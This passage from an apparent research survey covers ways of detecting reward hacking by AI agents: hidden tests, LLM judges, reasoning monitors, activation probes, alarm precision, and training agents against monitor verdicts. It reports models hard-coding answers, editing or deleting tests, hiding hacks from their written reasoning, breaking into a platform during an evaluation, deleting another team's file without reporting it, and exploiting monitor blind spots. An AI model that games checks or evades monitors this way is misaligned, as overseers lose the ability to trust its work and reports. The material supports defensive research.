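The file check flagged only Gemini, which edited the test script once and deleted it in five other runs. All six solutions were correct. Gemini deleted the script after the tests had passed, and Gabor and colleagues think it had learned to clean up its own test files. They counted the edit as reward hacking because it removed the time limit on the tests. The file check missed every hard-coded answer.

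The hidden tests flagged 14 runs, which had passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden one:

| What the reviewer found | Runs |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 |
| Legitimate solution that was too slow | 3 |
| Legitimate solution that missed an unusual case | 1 |

By the paper's counts, the hidden tests caught only about half of the reward hacks. Some of the hacks they missed passed both the visible and hidden tests. In others, the agent hard-coded just a few answers and failed even the visible tests. Three of Claude's heuristics also passed every test because the test cases covered the problem poorly.

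The GPT-5 judge did better, raising three false alarms and missing two of about a dozen hacks in 308 runs by Codex and Claude. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The judge did not see the tests, so code written to match the wrong answer may have looked like an honest mistake.

These figures probably overstate the judge's accuracy. Contest solutions are short, and Gabor and colleagues spot-checked some of the runs that no detector had flagged and assumed the rest were honest. They also cite an evaluation with longer tasks by METR, an organisation that assesses AI models. In that evaluation, GPT-5 again missed 16.7% of hacks, but its false-positive rate was 4.6% instead of 1%.

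The results also depend on whether heuristics count as reward hacking. GPT-5 labelled 4.5% of Claude's runs as reward hacking, but 25.3% as either reward hacking or heuristic.

Researchers can avoid uncertain labels by planting opportunities to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds detectable hacks to the tasks in Terminal Bench, a benchmark of coding and command-line work. A program can then identify an agent that uses one, without a judge or a human reviewer. This helps measure how often agents cheat, but the detector covers only the planted hacks. The shop would still need one of the other methods to catch its agent using a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

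### Several runs side by side

Judges did much worse on a harder benchmark. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) collected 517 coding conversations, 268 of which contained at least one hack. The conversations averaged 26 messages and covered 54 types of hack, from altered tests to code padded with comments to look better documented. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle and let them emerge gradually. Three software engineers reviewed the conversations and accepted about 81%.

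The researchers gave each judge one, five or ten conversations at a time and asked which contained hacks. They scored the answers with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hacked and clean conversations. The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% on single conversations and 63% on groups. The paper calls this score the "Detection Rate", but it is not the percentage of hacks found.

With nearly equal numbers of hacked and clean runs, random guessing would score about 50%. A judge can score lower by calling most runs clean, which is probably what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 was an extreme case on single runs, where every run it flagged was hacked but it missed most of the hacks.

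Grouping helps because a judge can compare a suspicious run with ordinary ones. In the researchers' tests of how well judges identified the type of hack, the judges improved most when the group grew from one run to five, and less when it grew from five to ten. They also did better when 90% of the group was clean than when 25% was. The shop could therefore show a judge each new run alongside several that people have already checked, although reading ten long logs takes more computation than reading one.

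When the judges detected a hack, they usually identified altered tests and special cases for tested inputs correctly. They were much worse at identifying leaked information, misuse of tools and changes of style meant to impress a grader. To recognise these, a judge has to understand what the task was for as well as which code changed.

Deshpande and colleagues examined the judges' explanations and found that judges often treated a user's acceptance of the work as proof that nothing was wrong. A developer who thanked the coding agent for its lookup could therefore make the judge less likely to flag it. Judges were also lenient when the agent openly described what it had done, and they dismissed some hacks as merely bad engineering.

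A language model wrote these runs following a plan, so they may differ from hacks that agents find themselves. The tested judges are also about a year old. But the contrast with *EvilGenie* suggests that a judge's good record on short files with hard-coded answers is weak evidence of how it will do on long conversations.

### The step at which hacking began

Comparison also helps find when a model starts to hack during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which an LLM judge scores each answer against a rubric, or list of criteria, and the score is the model's reward. If the judge has an unnoticed bias, such as favoring answers that praise themselves, the model can learn to exploit it instead of improving its answers.

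Normally nobody can measure this preference separately, so the researchers added one of their own:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b.

An ordinary judge gave the clean score. A second judge set b to 1 if the answer had the favoured feature and to 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in eight settings, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six.

They dated the onset of hacking using the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring answers with the favoured feature. They counted hacking as starting at the first step where both measurements exceeded their thresholds. Because any threshold is partly arbitrary, they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result.

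Their detector is itself an agent, which reads training logs. It received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, guessed what the shortcut might be, counted how often it appeared, and then narrowed down the step at which it had started to spread. The researchers compared it with a monitor that examined the model's reasoning one step at a time:

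| Task and favoured feature | Reference onset | Log-reading agent | Step-by-step reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Following instructions, particular words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Following instructions, fixed format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Health advice, self-praise | 460 | 454 | No alarm |
| Health advice, particular words | 91 | 86 | No alarm |
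| Health advice, blessing phrases | 68 | 75 | No alarm |

The agent's estimate of when hacking began was off by 20 steps on average. Its largest error, 82 steps, came on a run in which hacking spread slowly. Depending on the thresholds, the onset in that run was anywhere from step 301 to step 443, so the agent's answer is reasonable.

The reasoning monitor missed the hacking in all three health runs, even when it was also given the rewards. The sign of hacking in these runs is that answers wishing the patient well become increasingly common among the highest-scoring answers. A monitor that reads each step separately cannot detect this trend, because a single such answer is not suspicious. General coding agents with access to the logs noticed hacking in all six runs, but their estimates of when it began were less accurate.

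Hacking tended to begin earlier when the favoured feature was already about as common in good answers as in poor ones. In the two self-praise runs, the odds of a good answer containing the feature were about half those of a poor answer, and hacking did not begin until after step 450. This may be because ordinary training discourages a feature that is more common in poor answers, so the model takes longer to discover the bonus.

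All six runs contained hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on clean training. Each run also had only one added preference, but a real judge may have several.

### What the agent writes before it acts

An agent's reasoning can contain direct evidence of cheating. Before adding the lookup, the coding agent might write that the tests cover only six dates and that returning those six answers would be enough. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, which found that monitoring a coding agent's reasoning caught far more reward hacking than monitoring its actions alone.

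Government evaluators use similar methods. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes an LLM monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and actions, then labels both individual actions and whole runs. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on cheating that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still miss cases, the institute treats its estimates of cheating as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but also warns that it may have missed some. Checking alarms by hand removes false ones but does not find hacks that never triggered an alarm.

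The method depends on the reasoning being informative. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow written principles, including never to game an evaluation, and then trained it in coding environments that rewarded hacking. The model learned to hack despite its principles, and monitors flagged a smaller share of its hacks than of those by a gpt-oss-20b model trained only in those environments.

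A parallel experiment suggests one reason. The researchers rewarded both kinds of model for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics. The model with principles argued before 92% of its harmful answers that its rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without them. If a model justifies its hacks in the same way, a monitor may find an argument that the action is permitted instead of an admission of cheating.

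An agent's motive for an action may not be the obvious one. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing answer keys. A detector that looked only for copied answers could easily miss an agent with that aim.

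### Reading the activations

A language model computes large arrays of internal numbers, called activations, as it writes each token. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as input. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe-based monitor from 173,561 labelled coding runs by Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

The agent could edit the tests in some runs, but in others they were read-only, so it could cheat only through its solution. The model cheated unprompted in only 0.9% of 4,000 runs, so the researchers used prompts that permitted shortcuts. One prompt told the agent to make the tests report success "BY ANY MEANS NECESSARY". GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs, and fixed rules labelled the rest. A person checked 305 runs with help from a language model and agreed with 97% of the labels.

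The main version of the probe works in three steps:

1. For each token i, it joins the activations from two of the model's layers, numbers 18 and 24, into one list and rescales the list. Call the result xᵢ.
2. It computes a suspicion score, uᵢ = w · xᵢ + b, using weights w and a constant b learned from the labelled runs.
3. It averages the eight highest scores so far.

The probe uses only the highest scores, so it can react to a few suspicious tokens, such as those that delete a test, which an average over hundreds of ordinary tokens would hide. It adds only about 3 milliseconds because the agent already computes the activations.

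#### Attempts and successes

Jiang and colleagues gave each run two labels. The first records whether the agent attempted a shortcut. The second records whether it attempted one and succeeded, meaning that the code passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. An agent that deletes one failing test but then fails another visible test has attempted a shortcut without succeeding.

A detector's AUC here is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen hacking run a higher score than a randomly chosen honest run on the same problem. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the environment with editable tests, activation monitors trained on attempts had an AUC of 0.96 or more for detecting attempts. When trained on successes instead, the same monitors had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for detecting attempts. Most of these did worse than guessing because they tended to give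 attempts lower scores than honest runs.

Only 333 of the 2,478 hacking attempts in this part of the test data succeeded. If the training data were similar, a monitor trained to flag only successful hacks learned from many failed hacks labelled as acceptable. *EvilGenie* found the same weakness in hidden tests, which cannot flag an agent whose hack fails the visible tests. The effect was much smaller when the tests were read-only.

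#### How much the activations add

The next table compares several detectors of attempted reward hacking. The self-report probe reruns the model, adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" with the answer "Yes", and reads the activations at the end.

| Detector | Added time | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 features of the code's structure | 0.4 ms | 0.988 | 0.500 |
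| 22 features, including tested values that appear in the code | 1.2 ms | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B as a judge | 35.7 ms | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| Self-report probe | 30.8 ms | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| HackTrace, activations only | 3.2 ms | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| HackTrace, activations and the 22 features | 8.4 ms | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The combined version had an average AUC of 0.997. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 99% of shortcuts, compared with 91% to 93% for self-report probes.

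But in the second row, a simple program with no access to the activations also did very well. Prompts that openly permit cheating probably produce obvious cheating, so this data may understate how much activations would help detect subtler hacks. The first row shows the limits of simple checks more clearly, because features that were almost perfect when agents could edit the tests were no better than guessing when they could not.

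HackTrace can also score an unfinished answer. Three-quarters of the way through the agent's last turn, measured by the length of the finished answer, its AUC was 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a self-report probe at the same point. Because progress was not measured relative to when the shortcut appeared, the result does not show that HackTrace raises an alarm before the hack.

The probe is less reliable on kinds of cheating it was not trained on. When Jiang and colleagues left test tampering out of the training data, the AUC for detecting it was between 0.76 and 0.82. In a different coding environment, the main version's AUC fell to 0.634, while another version, which combined the token scores differently, reached 0.917. They had chosen the main version because it did best in cross-validation on their training data, so a developer would need labelled runs from the new environment to know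 which version to use.

### A suspicious state with nothing to exploit

An activation score may reflect a tendency to cheat rather than an act of cheating. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) tested what such a score predicts about an agent's next action. The agents did household tasks in a text-based simulation with added loopholes. For example, an agent could choose an easy grader or falsely claim to have finished.

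The researchers fine-tuned models on different proportions of harmless and reward-hacking examples. The Qwen model that exploited the loopholes most was trained on both kinds. Another Qwen model, trained only on hacking examples, had the highest average activation score but exploited the loopholes much less.

Wilhelm and Kao therefore combined the activation score with two other kinds of information. One was entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token:

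H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all possible next tokens v.

The other was context, such as the agent's previous action and whether a loophole was available. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, turned these inputs into a probability that the next action would be risky. The researchers then measured how many risky actions they would catch by flagging the 20% of steps with the highest probability:

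| Event to predict | Activation score only | With entropy added | With all internal features and context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad action (about 53% of steps) | 19.7% | Not reported | 30.6% |
| Use of a loophole (about 2.5% of steps) | 67.9% | 61.4% | 60.3% |

Flagging a fifth of the steps at random would catch 20% of the bad actions, so the activation score alone was useless for predicting bad actions in general. The extra information helped considerably. Bad actions were so common that even a perfect detector could catch only about 38% of them by flagging a fifth of the steps.

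The results for loopholes give less support to the paper's argument that activations need context. At this level of flagging, the activation score alone caught the most. Adding entropy improved precision averaged over all levels of recall, from 13.4% to 15.6%, but there were only 184 loophole uses to learn from. Even with the activation score alone, only about one flagged step in 12 came before a loophole was used. An operator could reasonably watch the agent more closely after such an alarm, but stopping it each time would interrupt a lot of harmless work.

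### From 0.8% to 62.8% of runs

The value of an alarm also depends on how often the agent cheats, which varies widely among current models. Gray Swan has measured how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The benchmark covers more than gaming tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report. The cheating rates are imprecise. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

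Suppose a company monitors these agents with a detector that has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. If π is the share of runs in which the agent cheats, the detector's precision is

0.90π / (0.90π + 0.05(1 − π)).

The next table applies this hypothetical detector to 1,000 runs of each model, using Gray Swan's cheating rates:

| Model | Runs with cheating | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
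|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 7 | 50 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41 | 37 | 48 | 43% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80 | 72 | 46 | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 186 | 167 | 41 | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 509 | 458 | 25 | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 628 | 565 | 19 | 97% |

An alarm is almost certainly correct for Grok 4.7 but probably false for GPT-6.2 Astra. A company that switched from Grok to Astra would have far less cheating, but its reviewers might see mostly false alarms and conclude that the detector had stopped working. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.7% for half of the alarms on Astra to be correct.

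The share of runs that a detector flags is also a poor estimate of how often the agent cheats. This detector would flag 5.7% of Astra's runs, about seven times the true rate. A researcher who knows the error rates can correct for them:

π = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05).

When cheating is rare, however, a small mistake in the detector's assumed error rates can make the estimate badly wrong. If the false-positive rate were really 4%, the detector would flag about 4.7% of Astra's runs, and the formula would give a negative cheating rate. Checking the flagged runs by hand is safer in such cases.

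Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when shortcuts are rare. HackTrace caught 99% of shortcuts with a false-positive rate of 1%, on data where about a fifth of the runs contained one. Without prompts that permitted cheating, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 0.9% of runs. If HackTrace's error rates stayed the same there, fewer than half of its alarms would be real.

A company could require two detectors to agree before raising an alarm. If both had 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and their errors were independent, together they would have 81% recall and a 0.25% false-positive rate. Precision on Astra would rise from 13% to about 72%. In *EvilGenie*, the judge and the hidden tests made different kinds of mistakes. For example, the GPT-5 judge wrongly flagged code that calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places, while the hidden tests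 flagged legitimate solutions that were too slow. But the hidden tests caught only about half of the hacks, so requiring both to agree would miss at least the other half.

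## Using a monitor's verdicts to train the agent

A developer who can detect bad behaviour may also want to train the agent to avoid it. WiseML did this to a limited extent by reducing the agent's reward for attempted violations. A monitor can also track which conditions the agent has met or broken and compute the whole reward from them.

*MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) tried this approach on a simulated racing car. The designer draws each goal as a state machine and attaches a reward to each state. The model checker UPPAAL then tests whether the rewards have certain properties for every input in the modelled range. The tool LARVA runs the same state machines as a monitor beside the learning agent and issues the rewards. The car's reward came from six machines with 21 states in total, and their goals included staying in the middle of the track, driving at 100 km/h on straights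 and avoiding damage.

The researchers compared this reward with an existing formula, averaging over 100 attempts to learn the track and complete 20 laps:

| | Existing formula, alone | Monitor's reward, alone | Existing formula, with opponents | Monitor's reward, with opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours needed | 3.4 | 2.1 | 13.1 | 12.0 |
| Episodes needed | 303 | 146 | 1,313 | 926 |
| Time in the middle of the track | 60.9% | 83.6% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
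| Time stuck | 5.3% | 4.6% | 29.7% | 37.2% |

The car learned faster with the monitor's reward than with the existing formula, but it got stuck more often among opponents. The two rewards also differ in content (the existing formula rewards speed without a target), so the results don't isolate the benefit of using a verified monitor.

As usual in formal verification, the proof covers only the formula, which may not match the intended property. One property is described as requiring a negative speed reward when the car is more than 10 km/h off its target. Its formula tests only whether the target minus the speed exceeds 10, so it covers a car that is too slow but not one that is too fast. Another is described as requiring a positive combined reward when the car is central, undamaged and within 10 km/h of its target. As printed, its formula also requires the car to be more than 10 km/h below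 the target. If both conditions refer to the same target, no state can meet them, and UPPAAL would confirm the property for any reward. This may only be a printing error, but a "verified" result would not reveal it to a designer.

*RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) connects a general-purpose monitor to OpenAI Gym, a standard toolkit for reinforcement learning. After each action, the software sends the new observation to the monitor and converts the verdict into a reward, without any change to the learning algorithm. The sample settings give +1 for "true", −1 for "false", and 0 for the two provisional verdicts, "currently true" and "currently false".

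These numbers matter as much as the formula. Under the tests-folder rule, the shop's coding agent would lose reward for editing the folder but gain none for leaving it alone, so this reward alone would not teach it to fix bugs. Under ¬delete U approve, if the monitor keeps returning "true" after a manager approves and the agent receives +1 each time, the agent can increase its total reward by prolonging the job, much as the CoastRunners boat kept circling its lagoon. Giving the reward only when the verdict changes would avoid this.

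### Training against a monitor's mistakes

The racing car's monitor read the car's position and speed directly from the simulator. A probe or an LLM judge makes mistakes, and once its verdicts affect the reward, training favours the violations it misses, so the agent can learn to evade detection.

A monitor's mistakes do more damage in training when they are systematic than when they are random. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks. If it misses the other 10% at random, every kind of hack is equally likely to be caught, so training doesn't favor any one kind. But if the missed hacks are all of one kind, that kind gets more reward than the others and becomes more common. The monitor's recall can then fall from 90% towards zero even though the monitor has not changed.

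*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-4B in three training environments. The model learned to reward hack in all three without any prompt encouraging it to.

| Environment | What earns reward | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Replacing the function that runs the tests |
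| Medical questions | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for a wrong answer that agrees with the patient | Endorsing the patient's wrong diagnosis |
| Short biographies | The number of facts (counted double), the share that are true, and writing quality | Inventing facts |

The researchers ran each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order. The model wrote no reasoning, so the monitors could use only its answers and activations. Most of the comparisons used the coding environment, where the model lost reward whenever a monitor flagged its answer. One monitor was an activation probe trained on general examples of deception and related behaviour, and another was a much larger Qwen model acting as a judge. For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by taking the correct labels and reversing a random 10%, 30% or 50% of them.

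Most runs with the probe or the judge still ended in hacking. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well, even when the probe or judge had been at least as accurate before training. The best explanation is that the simulated monitors' errors were random, so the model could not learn to exploit them.

A judge's accuracy before training also did not predict how well it would work during training. Four language models scored about the same on a fixed set of answers, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training, which led to less hacking. A fixed test only measures accuracy on the model's current answers, and training changes those answers in response to the judge. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with the original Qwen judge. Letting the judge reason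 before answering improved the Qwen judge but made GLM 5.1 worse.

### When an honest attempt pays better

Random errors still matter, because they affect whether hacking is worth it. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90%-accurate simulated monitor, a hack earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. Both figures can be reproduced by assuming that a flagged answer loses 3 points, every hack succeeds and all the code compiles. If q is the monitor's accuracy and s is the chance that an honest attempt solves the problem, the expected rewards are

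hack: 0.5 + 3 − 3q

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − q).

With q = 0.9 and s = 0.35, roughly the model's success rate when hacking took off, these give 0.8 and 1.25. The same formulas show what happens with other monitors and harder problems:

| Monitor | Hack | Honest attempt, 35% chance of success | Honest attempt, 10% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 | 0.80 |
| 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
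| 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Perfect | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0.80 |

An honest attempt has a higher expected reward than hacking when s > 2(1 − q), where s is the model's solve rate on the problem and q is the monitor's accuracy. With a 90%-accurate monitor, hacking still has the higher expected reward on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. False alarms raise this threshold because they take reward away from honest attempts.

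This fits another result from Wong and colleagues. On their standard problems, all ten unmonitored runs ended in hacking. On an easier set, 60% of runs did, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easier runs made little difference, so the easier problems did more than postpone the hacking.

### Stronger penalties and discarded answers

The researchers also varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. Light or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking. Heavier penalties suppressed it more but also increased the model's incentive to learn about the monitor instead of the task. At the heaviest setting, with a penalty proportional to the probe's or judge's score, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

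Screening instead drops flagged answers from the training data without penalising them. With probes, screening prevented the loss of sensitivity that penalties caused, although in some runs the agent still hacked through mistakes the probe had made from the start. Screening brought no benefit with judges.

A probe trained on answers from three earlier hacking runs suppressed hacking much better than the general probe. When the researchers repeated those three runs with the new probe in place, none ended in hacking, and the probe stayed sensitive. In seven new runs it still suppressed hacking, but it lost about as much sensitivity as the general probe had. A low hacking rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the monitor is still sensitive. Repeating the same runs is too expensive for most large-scale training.

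In the other two environments, Wong and colleagues then lowered the alarm threshold, used easier problems, and either screened with the probe or switched to a more capable judge. Compared with no monitor, hacking on the medical questions fell by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, matching the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge.

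In the biographies, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, and the probe reduced it by only 9. The share of true facts was 23% before training, 11% after training without a monitor, and 32% after training with the improved judge. Training on a reward that didn't count the number of facts double raised the share to 49%, so correcting the reward worked better than monitoring a bad one.

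The medical probe shows that a monitor can be useful in training even if it would make a poor alarm. At its first threshold, it caught 18% of hacks in the researchers' test data and flagged 10% of acceptable answers. At the lower threshold, it caught 75% of hacks and flagged 48% of acceptable answers. An alarm with that many false positives would be impractical, but in training, wrongly discarding an answer mainly means using more computation to produce another.

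However, the researchers chose the thresholds for these two environments using labelled examples of the hacks, which a developer facing an unknown hack would not have. The experiments also cover only one small model, and larger ones may adapt to a monitor in more sophisticated ways.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to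 36.4%.

A monitor that counted those terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. Even a monitor that read the reasoning perfectly could have caught at most about 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end, because the reasoning didn't mention the rest. If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46.

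The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacking at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty probably caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa cite the incident to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

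Leaving the reasoning alone may not be enough to keep it informative. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with no monitor in the reward at all. They gave the models one instruction and rewarded them for something else:

| Task | Instruction | What earned reward | Hacking rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Stay within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
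| Judging | Score two equally good answers | Favouring Gemini's answer over Claude's | 93–100% |
| Coding | Write a correct program | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% |

A language model then read the task and the reasoning, but not the final output, and decided whether the trained model was pursuing a different goal. It flagged only 18% of the hacking runs on average. In the writing task, some outputs were three times the permitted length although the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Yan and Hewitt suggest that the models mainly reason about what is in the prompt, which does not include the reward.

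A word count would have caught every hack in the writing task, so the result concerns what the agent's reasoning reveals, not what monitors in general can detect. The rewards were also unusually perverse because they were withheld from programs for being correct, which a real set of tests would not do even if it failed to cover a case such as the year 2100.

To make reward hacking easier to detect, Yan and Hewitt add a description of what the reward favours to the prompt during training. A language model proposes candidate descriptions by comparing answers that received high and low rewards during training. They keep the one that most helps an untrained model earn reward. With this description in its prompt, one coding model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to produce a buggy solution. On two scores that combine detecting hacks with avoiding false alarms, the method raised the average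 by 24 and 42 percentage points. It does not correct the reward that encourages hacking.

### Hacking that stayed low

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) report the most encouraging result for training on verdicts in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They trained gpt-oss-20b in a coding environment with known loopholes, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. The model rarely exploited these loopholes at first but did so often after 360 steps of ordinary training.

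The researchers built their monitor before that training began. A separate language model wrote examples of using a loophole, of considering one but solving the problem honestly, and of solving the problem without considering one. The monitor learned to recognise the first kind from the original gpt-oss-20b's activations as it processed these texts. When applied to the later version of the model, which did hack, the monitor flagged every hacked response in a test set.

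Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the training with this monitor as part of the reward, keeping the monitor fixed. The reward penalized flagged tokens and gave heavily flagged responses no credit for passing the tests. Hacking stayed low in all three runs for 720 steps, twice the length of the original training. The models also passed more held-out tests without detected hacking than models trained without the monitor. A simple linear probe built from the same examples did about as well, so the result does not depend on the paper's more elaborate monitor.

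In another version, the researchers added the monitor's score directly to the training loss, so each update could adjust the model's weights specifically to lower that score. By step 720, the monitor no longer flagged known examples of hacking when the researchers passed them through the trained model. It still flagged nearly all of them after training with the adjusted reward.

This seems to conflict with Wong and colleagues' finding that a penalty based on a probe usually failed. The most likely reason is the difference in training data. Wong and colleagues' general probe was trained on examples of deception unrelated to the coding task, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu's monitors were trained on examples of the same loopholes that the model could use. Wong and colleagues' probe did much better when it was trained on the specific hack. But the two studies also used different models, environments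 and penalty methods, and any of these could also explain the different results.

The low hacking rate may also be an underestimate, because the paper's labelling rules only search the final answer for known exploits. A response that used an unanticipated exploit could count as a success.

### Keeping a monitor in reserve

The main argument for keeping a monitor out of training is that its verdicts remain useful as evidence of the agent's behavior. Suppose the shop trains its coding agent on a judge's verdicts, and the judge's alarms fall from 10% of runs to 1%. The agent may be cheating less, or it may have learned to cheat in ways the judge doesn't detect. A second monitor that never affected the reward could help show which happened.

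That second monitor must differ enough from the first. In three of Wong and colleagues' runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34%. All four were language models with the same prompt, so they probably shared weaknesses. For the shop, hidden tests or a person's review would be a more independent check than another judge.

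The argument for training on verdicts is that detection alone leaves the developer with an agent that cheats. All ten unmonitored runs on the standard coding problems ended in hacking, so a developer who only watched would have had to discard every model. Discarding models is also a mild form of training on the monitor, because the developer keeps a model only if the monitor passes it. But choosing among ten finished models exploits the monitor's mistakes far less than using the monitor to grade the roughly 100,000 answers in a single run.

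This evidence gives a developer good reason to train on verdicts about the agent's actions, preferably from a monitor built for the hacks expected in that environment, and to avoid penalizing its reasoning. The reasoning may still become less informative, since Wong and colleagues cite work by Drori and colleagues suggesting that penalties on outputs alone can have this effect. The monitors held out of training should therefore include one that does not rely on the reasoning.

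The tests-folder rule is an easier case because a monitor that takes its events from the file system makes few mistakes that the agent could learn to exploit. The shop could therefore safely penalise edits to the folder during training. The shop would still have to check whether the agent had switched to the lookup, which that monitor doesn't flag.

The shop can test any monitor it trains on as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did, by saving examples of known hacks, passing them through the agent after each round of training, and checking that the monitor still flags them. This can show that a probe has lost sensitivity even when the agent has not cheated recently. A judge that reads only text would give the saved examples much the same verdict every time, so to test it the shop would need to label new runs by hand.

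## What monitors miss when the objective cannot be fully written down

The shop's file monitor raises no alarm when the coding agent adds its lookup, because the tests-folder rule permits it.

Two sets of runs make the problem precise. Let P be the set of runs that the monitor permits, and let I be the set of runs that the people responsible intend or would accept. A miss is a run in P but not in I. A false alarm is a run in I but not in P. Suppose the monitor applies "never edit the tests folder" perfectly, so that any remaining error comes from the rule:

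| Run | In P (permitted) | In I (intended) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the leap-year calculation | Yes | Yes | No alarm, correctly |
| Adds a lookup of the expected answers | Yes | No | Miss |
| Rewrites a correct test so that faulty code passes | No | No | Correct alarm |
| Repairs a test that treats 2100 as a leap year, at the developer's request | No | Yes | False alarm |

If the developer adds a second rule that permits the set Q, the two rules together permit only P ∩ Q, so a new rule can remove misses but never a false alarm. An exception can remove false alarms, but it cannot remove misses and may add them. For example, "unless the developer has asked for a test repair" would permit the last run, but also a run in which the agent receives such a request and changes the wrong test.

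What a monitor flags also depends on whether the specification allows or forbids actions it doesn't mention. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an email agent that must answer messages from a certain sender unless the address is a no-reply one. The agent satisfies this rule even if it leaks a password between reading a message and answering it. If the specification instead forbids everything except reading and answering emails, the leak becomes a violation, but so does checking a calendar to answer a question about a meeting, unless that is explicitly allowed too.

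Nobody has a complete description of I. People can usually recognise a member when they see one, though they may disagree about borderline cases.

### When one reward can be hacked relative to another

The two sets describe individual runs. A different problem arises when training, or a developer choosing between agents, favours whatever scores well. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a search of this kind is safe. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under a proxy, and J₂(π) its expected total under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

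J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

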